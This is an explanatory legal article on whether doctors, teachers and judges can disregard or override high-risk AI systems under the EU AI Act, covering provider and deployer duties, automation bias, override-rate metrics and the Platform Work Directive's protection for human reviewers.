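# Human oversight of high-risk AI in the EU: can doctors, teachers and judges override the system?

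## Which AI systems the rules cover, and what overriding one means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a handful of practices, such as social scoring, places few requirements on most systems, and reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. One of these requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to follow what the system does and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act guarantees this only for high-risk systems.

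The provider and the deployer share the duties. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, such as a hospital, school or court. Under Springlex's text of *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This overseer may be the professional who takes the decision, such as a teacher who checks machine-marked essays, or a colleague who monitors the system for a whole department.

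### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on regulated products, including the Medical Devices Regulation. According to the *Article 6* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, an AI system is high-risk if it is either such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives a medical example, the AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

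The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route a little. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A function that only logs how long the surgical robot's operations take would probably not count as one.

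An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex names eight areas, including education and the administration of justice, and lists particular uses within each. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. It includes software that scores exams for teachers and software that helps judges work through the facts and law of a case. It can also affect doctors, since it includes systems that sort emergency calls.

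For these listed uses, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system can qualify before anyone has used it. The provider assesses this before the system reaches the market, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

### The filter, and the reviewer who changes nothing

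Some software touches a listed use without affecting anyone's fate. Article 6(3) therefore contains a filter: a provider may exempt a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate with examples:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can pass. Software that scores or ranks the applications cannot.
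- **Improving the result of a finished human activity.** A tool may flag contradictions in a completed decision. If it puts forward a substantially different solution, it has gone beyond improving.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them.** A tool may point out that a teacher's marks for one class depart from that teacher's usual pattern. It may not propose new marks, and nobody may change the old ones on the strength of the alert without a proper human review.
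- **A preparatory task.** A tool can supply an official with the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. Once it recommends an outcome or evaluates the claim itself, the exemption is gone.

The Commission reads all four narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot get around the rules by splitting one system into several modules that each look minor, because the Commission considers what the modules do together. It applies the same approach to agentic systems, in which several AI components act in linked steps.

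According to the Commission, having a teacher confirm every mark does not by itself take an essay-scoring system out of the high-risk category, because that status depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. The review can count only as evidence that the system itself performs a procedural or preparatory task, or refines work a person has already completed. I think this is the only workable reading because the duty to make human oversight effective follows from high-risk status. A provider could otherwise avoid that duty simply by promising that someone would oversee the system.

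The filter also does not apply to the product route, so the maker of an AI-driven surgical robot cannot use it. It cannot exempt a system that profiles people either. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Sorting people by age alone need not be profiling, but a tool that predicts how each pupil will perform and suggests a school track accordingly is a much clearer case of it. Such a tool would stay high-risk even if it played only a small part in the final decision.

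The filter's weakness is that providers assess their own systems and have a commercial interest in finding that a condition applies. A provider must document its assessment, give it to the authorities on request and register the exempted system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in the Digital Omnibus, but the legislators kept it in a simpler form. Outsiders can therefore at least find out that a provider has claimed the exemption.

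This interpretation is provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission scheduled a public consultation until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the final guidelines were due to be adopted by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

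### Chatbots with no fixed purpose

The rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because it can mark an essay or summarise a case file even if its maker designed it for neither task. In the draft, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product. If the provider markets it as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them.

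DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats this as close to a presumption against broadly marketed tools and mentions ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the products that raise the question. The firm expects the presumption to be hard to escape.

If a provider does exclude exam marking clearly and everywhere, but a school sets the chatbot up to mark exams anyway, the school has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to share documentation and technical access with the new provider, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. The school would therefore be poorly placed to answer for the design of a system it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

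### The duties do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The new dates also apply to the human-oversight requirement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, and to the deployer's duty to assign overseers. In December 2026, a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system is therefore relying on other law and on the hospital's own rules.

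The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Providers and deployers already have a duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who operate their systems, though they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus softened this duty too.

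The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. For example, a company that first sells an essay-scoring system to a private school in October 2027 could still sell the same model to other private schools in 2029 without meeting the oversight requirements, provided the design stays the same.

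Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This date appears in the Regulation's paragraph on systems already on the market, which suggests that it is a final deadline for old systems and does not give new ones a later start. A court that buys a newly launched system in 2028 may therefore not be able to wait until 2030. Cooley, however, presents the date as a general extension for the public sector.

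A less noticed clause, which could matter more to hospitals, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. In those cases, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 on human oversight. For some medical devices, it could therefore narrow the provider's duty to design for oversight before that duty takes effect. The clause does not let the Commission limit the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers, which is in Article 26.

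### Four ways to depart from a system

Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping are different acts, as one example can show. Suppose a school uses an AI system to mark 120 exam essays. The pass mark is 10 out of 20, and the system gives one pupil's essay a 9.

The teacher *disregards* the output if she reads the essay, forms her own view and enters a 13 without giving the 9 any weight. She *overrides* it if the 9 is already recorded as the provisional mark and she replaces it with a 13. The pupil gets a 13 either way, but in the second case the 9 was the default and would have counted if she had done nothing.

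*Reversing* comes later, after the 9 has gone out and the school has moved the pupil to a remedial class. Somebody must then correct the mark and undo what followed from it, which may need the head teacher's consent as well as the teacher's. The pupil can return to the old class but cannot get back the weeks of missed lessons, and after surgery it may be impossible to reverse anything.

She *stops* the system if she notices that it marks down every essay with a crooked scan and halts the run with 80 essays left. Stopping concerns outputs the system has not yet produced. The Act, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, calls for the system to halt in a safe state. For essays, that could mean returning the unmarked ones to a human marker. Bringing a surgical robot to a safe state in the middle of an incision is an engineering problem.

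Outside legal texts, people use "override" more loosely, for any decision that departs from the system's output. The rates below are based on that broader meaning.

### Two biases and three rates

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same person can show both, trusting a system on routine cases and dismissing it on unusual ones.

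Three rates help distinguish useful overrides from needless ones. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the human overrides. The error-catching rate is the share of wrong outputs that the human overrides, and the needless-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the human overrides.

In an invented example, a system classifies each of 200 X-rays as showing a fracture or no fracture. It is right on 180 and wrong on 20. Two doctors review all 200, and each reaches a different answer from the system's on 22 of them.

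| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | 12 | 2 |
| Correct outputs overridden (of 180) | 10 | 20 |
| Override rate | 11% | 11% |
| Error-catching rate | 60% | 10% |
| Needless-override rate | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 38 |

Both doctors override the system at the same rate, but Doctor A slightly reduces the number of errors, while Doctor B nearly doubles it. Doctor A misses 8 of the system's 20 errors and adds 10 of her own, which leaves 18 wrong decisions. A hospital that logs only how often its doctors override the system could not tell the two apart. To do so, it would have to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong.

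Automation bias would lower the rate at which people catch the system's errors, and algorithm aversion would raise the rate at which they override it needlessly. Neither rate proves that bias is the cause, since a doctor may also miss an error because a fracture is hard to see.

Doctor A catches most of the system's errors but improves on it only slightly, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Each percentage point of needless overriding therefore adds nine times as many errors as a percentage point of error-catching removes. To improve on this system, a doctor needs an error-catching rate more than nine times her needless-override rate. If the system were wrong on only 2 of the 200 images, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

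## What the AI Act requires so that a person can override

A teacher can correct an AI system's mark from 9 to 13 only if the system lets her edit it, she has permission to do so, and she has enough knowledge and time to notice the error. The AI Act divides responsibility for meeting these conditions. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who can oversee it. Neither article gives the teacher a duty or a right of her own.

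The Digital Omnibus left the wording of both articles unchanged. It also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying them, which could still settle points that the text leaves open.

### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) of the AI Act, in the version the European Commission reproduces, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A marking program that lets teachers change a mark only through a menu that is very hard to find would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the provider promised effective oversight in the manual.

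Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Its purpose is therefore more to prevent harm than to improve accuracy. A system that regularly marks down pupils who write in their second language harms their rights even if its average accuracy is excellent, while one that gives a 16 where an examiner would give a 16.5 does not. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes a tired teacher approving a whole batch unread.

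Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them in, where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a marking program could have a built-in measure that hides its mark until the teacher has entered her own. The provider could also instruct the school, as deployer, to have a second teacher reread every tenth essay. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before the system reaches the market.

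The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable its overseers to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected results;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system informs or recommends and a person decides;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, so that a teacher knows whether a 9 predicts an examiner's mark or ranks the essay against the rest of the class;
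- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Point (d) covers the ability to override. The provider can meet it by making marks editable and including a way to recall marks already sent out, but no provider can ensure that the head teacher will agree to a change. Article 14 also does not oblige anyone to use the ability, so a teacher who could override every mark is still "enabled" in the sense of the text even if they never open an essay.

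The provider must enable each of the five points only "as appropriate and proportionate". This limit is sometimes sensible. Nobody can reverse an incision, and a program that marks essays overnight and releases nothing until morning may not need an emergency stop. But the provider first decides what is appropriate and proportionate, and may be the only one to do so before the sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require outside assessors, according to the recitals of the Omnibus.

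A provider probably could not use this reservation to stop teachers from changing a mark. The reservation appears in the fourth paragraph, but the duty to make effective oversight possible is in the first, which has no such reservation. It would be hard to call a system effectively overseen if no teacher could change its marks. The reservation gives providers more room to decide how thoroughly an interface explains a mark, for example, or how often it reminds the teacher of her own bias.

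### When two people must confirm

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This reverses the usual default. A school can let a machine's mark stand unless somebody changes it, but nobody can act on a face match until two people have confirmed it. An inattentive overseer who does nothing therefore delays the match instead of letting an error through. She can still confirm a match without checking it, and two people who both trust the machine may make the same mistake.

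The two-person rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. Union or national law can set the rule aside in these areas as disproportionate. The rule also does not apply to doctors, teachers or judges using other kinds of high-risk system. For them, the Act does not require a second person to check the output, or anyone to confirm it before it takes effect.

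### What the instructions must tell the school

The provider passes on what it knows about the system to the school through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain at a minimum. The items directly relevant to overriding include the system's expected accuracy and what may reduce it; foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights; information for interpreting the output; and the oversight measures under Article 14. The provider must also report performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate", and describe what the system can do to explain its output "where applicable".

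Accuracy figures matter because the acceptable number of needless overrides depends on how often the system is wrong, as with the two doctors and their X-rays. A teacher should review a system's grading differently if she thinks it errs on one essay in five than if she thinks it errs on one in a hundred. She can't tell from an overall figure which essays the system got wrong, so known weak spots, such as handwritten scans or unusually short answers, are more useful to her.

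The instructions have to be comprehensible to deployers, but Article 13 does not require anyone to give them to the teacher who oversees the system. If they stay with the school's IT department, the provider may have complied with the article even though the teacher does not know what they say.

### What the school must add

The deployer has to close that gap. Its core duty, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to have overseers with competence, training and authority, and "the necessary support". For a marking system, competence presumably means being able to mark essays, and training means knowing the particular program. Authority is the closest the Act comes to a power to override. A teacher who needs the head's signature for every changed mark has little of it. The Act does not define support. In a school, it would most naturally mean time to read the essays, but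 a school could argue that a help desk is support too.

Deployers must also take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. This gives the provider's recommendations legal force. If the instructions call for a second teacher to reread every tenth essay, the school has to arrange it.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities, but only "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A school may therefore choose which teacher rereads the sample and when, but it may not drop the sample for lack of staff. If the provider has indicated nothing about pace or staffing, though, only the words "necessary support" limit the school's freedom.

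Other paragraphs of Article 26 deal with problems that go beyond a single essay. The school must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used properly, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suppose six teachers independently raise the marks of pupils with dyslexia. Each has corrected some essays, but only the school can see the pattern and suspend the system, and it can see the pattern only if somebody collects the corrections.

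The school must also tell pupils that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. A pupil who knows this can ask a teacher to review the decision. The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so this provision does not require anyone to notify a patient whose scan goes through an AI-based medical device.

Before first use, many deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies and to private bodies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education, healthcare and the administration of justice among the services that private bodies may provide. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. A school must therefore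 write down who will check the marks before it uses the system, but it does not have to show that the checks work. It may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. Like the duty to inform, this duty covers only Annex III uses.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law-journal article, argues that national authorities may require more than the minimum in Article 27 but may not add to the provider's duties, which the Act fully harmonises. If that is right, a country could make its schools examine their oversight arrangements more rigorously, but it could not require the companies that sell to them to provide a better override screen.

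### One marking system, three parties

The school in the earlier example, with its 120 exam essays, buys a program that displays each essay beside a proposed mark, with a box for changing it. In the instructions, the provider reports good overall accuracy, warns of weaker results on handwritten scans and says that a teacher should review each mark. The school gives one teacher a short training session and a three-hour evening for the review, or 90 seconds per essay. She approves nearly every mark, including the 9 that should have been a 13.

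| What the teacher needs | From the provider | From the school | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to change the mark | An editable mark and a way to recall it | Authority to change it | The box works, but school rules require the head's approval |
| Knowledge of weak spots | Accuracy figures and known limits | Training that passes them on | The instructions never reach her |
| Resistance to automation bias | An interface that keeps her aware of it | Training and a bearable workload | The provider prints a warning and the school leaves it at that |
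| Legible essays | Specifications for the scans, when appropriate | Scans that meet them, where it controls the input | Each blames the other for a crooked page |
| Time to read | Perhaps a recommended pace | "Necessary support" | Neither names a figure |

The last row shows where this school's oversight failed, and both organisations have a defence. The provider can say it told the school to have every mark reviewed and does not control the school's timetable. The school can say it followed the instructions, which set no minimum time, and organised its staff as Article 26(3) allows. A market surveillance authority could reject both defences, but only by relying on very general wording. It could find that effective oversight required the provider to consider how long a review takes, and that the school did not give its reviewers the necessary support by allowing them 90 seconds.

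The position might be clearer if the school had switched off the review screen and sent the marks straight to the register. Under Article 25, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. Removing the step at which a person could override the system could well count as a substantial modification. If so, the school itself would be responsible for making the system comply with Article 14.

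The teacher is not among the parties who can be fined under the Act. She is the deployer only if she uses the system under her own authority, as a self-employed tutor or a doctor in private practice might.

### Logs, explanations and fines

Anyone checking afterwards what happened to the 9 has to rely on the records. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events relevant to spotting risks and to the deployer's monitoring. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require a record that a person changed an output, who did it or why.

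*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with the article when people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight, each transfer of authority and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline, so it is unknown how well the scheme would work in a busy school. The text of the law gives this reading some support, because a school can hardly monitor a system if its teachers correct errors without leaving a record. A provider could still reply that Article 12 covers how the system functions, not what its users do.

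*Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's website, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The pupil moved to a remedial class could learn whether the teacher had formed her own view or had accepted the 9, but Article 86 does not entitle the pupil to a second reading or a new mark. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

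Fines back up only some of these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, providers who breach their obligations, which include building systems that people can oversee, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to deployers who breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a provider with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000.

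That list omits Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for skipping an impact assessment or refusing an explanation are left to national law. Each Member State also decides whether and how far authorities may fine public bodies. Most deployers in this field are state schools, public hospitals or courts, so in some countries they may face no fines for breaching Article 26.

### Awareness of automation bias

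Of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4), only point (b), awareness of automation bias, concerns the overseer's knowledge of herself rather than the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the legislative history to explain why legislators chose this one.

They object first to the word "aware". A provider may read it as a duty to notify users, and so add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. But some measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and the wording of point (b) does not cover them.

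Their second objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. According to the psychological research they cite, its causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the result and the social environment, as well as interface design. The provider controls little beyond the interface and the instructions. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think one can plausibly read a duty for deployers into it.

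Interface design also plays no part in whether a system is classified as high-risk under the Act. An interface that encourages people to click "accept" does not make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) can even exempt a system because it only supports a human decision, although automation bias can let the system's output decide the case. Article 14 then does not apply to the exempted system at all. The two scholars suggest that providers be required to address automation bias in the self-assessment they use to claim the exemption.

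A provider anxious to comply could also show so many warnings about the system's reliability that overseers start rejecting good outputs, for example by changing a pupil's correct pass to a fail. If the system is right nine times out of ten, this can easily do more harm than the automation bias the warnings were meant to correct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted such errors in order to preserve human autonomy.

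Enforcement is even harder. One wrongly approved essay does not prove automation bias, since the teacher may simply have misjudged it. Showing a tendency requires many decisions and a standard for which ones were right, and sometimes no standard is agreed. In an example the pair take from other researchers, a provider of hiring software treats its selection as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether she has shown automation bias or used her judgement. The pair expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for example by checking timestamps for decisions made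 implausibly fast.

The best reply to this criticism is in the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that a system's design make oversight effective. Awareness is only one of five abilities that serve this duty. On this reading, a warning in the manual is not enough if teachers go on approving marks without reading them. Laux and Ruschemeier take this view themselves. They argue that a provider must do more than supply the warning, because a requirement of effectiveness means little if nobody checks whether the measures worked.

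The Act can also address the context of use without being amended. Oversight measures must suit that context, so a provider who knows that schools mark essays in large batches should plan for it. The provider can set a maximum number of essays per hour as a measure for the school, as deployer, to apply. Article 13 requires the provider to include this limit in the instructions, Article 26 obliges the school to follow them, and Article 99 allows a fine if it does not.

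The weakness is that providers have little commercial reason to limit how their systems are used. Schools buy marking software to save time, and a company that writes "no more than 15 essays an hour" into its instructions reduces the time its product can save. Competitors that set no limit will look cheaper to run. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the Act ignores design, but on context it shows only that the Act permits a solution. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and to hold deployers as well as providers to it. That would at least give all competitors the same starting point. A European standard on human oversight is still in draft.

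Complying with the AI Act may not be enough under other law either. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice examined whether an automated score had been decisive for the final decision, even though a person formally had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still have taken an automated decision. For the school, whether the machine's mark in fact determined the result would then matter more than whether an override box existed.

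### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs enough power to influence the system and its effects, access to relevant knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The Act covers a person's power to override fairly well. Article 14 requires that they have the means to override or stop the system, and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to do so. The Act covers the knowledge they need through instructions, training and the duty to make outputs interpretable, with the gaps already described.

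Self-control includes being aware of automation bias, but it takes more than awareness. A teacher marking her hundredth essay at eleven at night may know all about automation bias and still lack the concentration to resist it. Only the school can do much about that, as part of the "support" the Act requires.

The Act hardly addresses whether the person overseeing the system has fitting intentions. A teacher with the authority, training and time to override a proposed mark may only want to finish marking. Another may distrust the system on principle and change marks to prove a point. A school that pays its markers per essay, or questions every departure from the proposed mark, gives them reasons to accept it. Such a school could still meet each requirement in Articles 14 and 26.

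## Whether the professional holds a right to override

A "right to override" would be a right the overseer could enforce against her employer. Suppose the teacher from the earlier example changes 30 of the 120 proposed marks. The head thinks this defeats the purpose of buying the software, takes her off exam marking and gives her a poor appraisal. She would want to know which rule, if any, the head has broken, and whether she can do anything about it herself.

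The AI Act gives little help to a teacher whose head penalises her in an appraisal for changing the system's marks. Article 26 obliges the school to choose overseers with the necessary "authority", and the head has arguably taken that authority back by punishing her. But the Act gives her no way to enforce the school's duty. A market surveillance authority may act against the school, but that would not correct her appraisal. She could still argue before an employment court that her employer may not discipline her for doing what EU law requires it to let her do. Whether that argument succeeds depends on national employment law.

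### Complaints, reports and plain overrides

The Act does give individuals a few rights. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*), in this case the pupil. Article 85 lets anyone, including a teacher, complain about a suspected infringement. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complaints made through the EU's own complaints tool are not anonymous, which may put off an employee already in trouble.

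Whistleblowers have better protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 87*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. The directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that this protection covers such reports from 2 August 2026.

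However, the Act protects people who report bad oversight better than people who carry out good oversight, because changing a mark is not a report. A teacher who corrects 30 essays and tells nobody has no protection under Article 87, while a colleague who reports that the school punishes corrections may be protected without having corrected any.

Even the report would be premature today, because Article 26 does not bind the school until December 2027. The EU-level reporting channel may also be the wrong one. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, it is open to people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. A teacher complaining about her school's use of an ordinary marking program would normally have to go to a national authority.

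### A directive that does protect overseers

Another EU law gives human overseers a protection that the teacher lacks. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. These companies use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Under Article 10(2), they must employ enough people to oversee such decisions, and those people "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

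Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a courier for suspected fraud, and a reviewer at the platform restores the account because she sees that the courier was in hospital. If her manager threatens to dismiss her for overriding the software often, the directive protects her against dismissal on that ground.

| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is overseeing what | Overseers of high-risk AI systems | People who oversee automated decisions about platform workers |
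| Competence, training and authority | Required | Required, expressly including authority to override |
| Staffing | "Necessary support" | "Sufficient human resources" |
| Protection from dismissal and discipline | None | Express |
| Decisions reserved to a human | None in general | Suspending or ending an account or contract, and similar decisions |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | 2 December 2026, through national law |

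The words "or its equivalent" could matter a great deal. McClune's opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) describes experienced staff who lost their jobs to AI and now supervise the software as contractors. A company can stop sending a contractor work without dismissing her, and a protection limited to dismissal would not cover this.

A reviewer who is dismissed for overriding the system may still struggle to prove it. Article 23 of the directive covers platform workers, such as couriers and drivers, who lose their contract after using their rights under the directive. Once they establish facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The article does not cover the reviewer in the office. Unless national law is more generous, she would have to show that the platform dismissed her for her overrides, even if it says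 that she was slow.

The directive also leaves open how an employer may respond to bad overrides. Doctor B, in the earlier example, changed 20 correct X-ray results and only 2 wrong ones, and any employer would want to retrain her or give her other work. Platforms could not manage their reviewers if Article 10(2) protected every override regardless of quality. But if it allowed an employer to punish any override that turned out to be wrong, reviewers would change only the most obvious errors. A sensible reading would protect the individual decision and let the employer act on poor performance over many cases.

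Breaches of Articles 7 to 11, which include the protection of overseers, carry the same maximum fine as the most serious breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Most countries have missed the deadline

Member States had to turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four did so on time, according to a report published the next day, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). On the eve of the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

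An EU directive, unlike a regulation such as the AI Act, normally binds private companies only through national law, so a reviewer at a private platform in Berlin cannot simply cite Article 10(2) of the directive against her employer. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot grant a protection that German law rules out.

Countries that miss the deadline risk fines. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over another directive, which protects whistleblowers. Article 87 of the AI Act relies on that directive for protection against retaliation, so weak national rules would weaken that article too.

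Even in the countries that met the deadline, few doctors or teachers will gain from the directive's protection for overseers. The directive concerns decisions about people who work through a platform. Such platforms have spread to health and care work, so a nurse who gets her shifts through an app may well be covered as a worker. A human must then make any decision to suspend her. But the directive does not protect her when she overrules an AI system that ranks her patients by urgency.

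Member States and trade unions could fill the gap. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets Member States adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and allow collective agreements that do so. A teachers' union could therefore negotiate a clause that protects anyone who overrides the system in good faith from suffering for it. A clause that keeps the number of changed marks out of appraisals would have solved the problem of the teacher with 30 corrections.

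### Judges, doctors and teachers

Some professionals already have independence under law much older than the AI Act, and judges have the most. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees everyone a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. If a court administrator told a judge to accept a system's assessment of a case, the instruction itself would threaten that guarantee. The guarantee exists for the people before the court, but judges also benefit from it, because safeguards against removal and outside instructions are part of what makes a tribunal independent.

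Under national professional rules, a doctor's independence is generally a duty to treat the patient according to her own clinical judgement, and she answers for that judgement. A hospital may decide which scanner to buy and which protocol to follow, but if it orders her to accept a diagnosis she believes is wrong, she can reply that she is not allowed to. This is a good defence against an instruction, but it is less useful against softer pressure, such as a manager who keeps asking why she departs from the system more often than her colleagues do.

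Teachers have the weakest claim to a right to override. A schoolteacher usually works under a head's direction, and the final mark may legally be the school's or an examination board's decision. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom, but this is more likely to help a university professor than a schoolteacher who objects to a marking procedure. The teacher's contract, the school's rules and any collective agreement will probably settle most disputes.

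Checking only whether a human was present can miss the difference between the professions. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of a prisoner applying for parole, whose report includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. A prison officer handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the decision based on it, which the judge makes. The officer's presence therefore adds no human control, however experienced the officer is.

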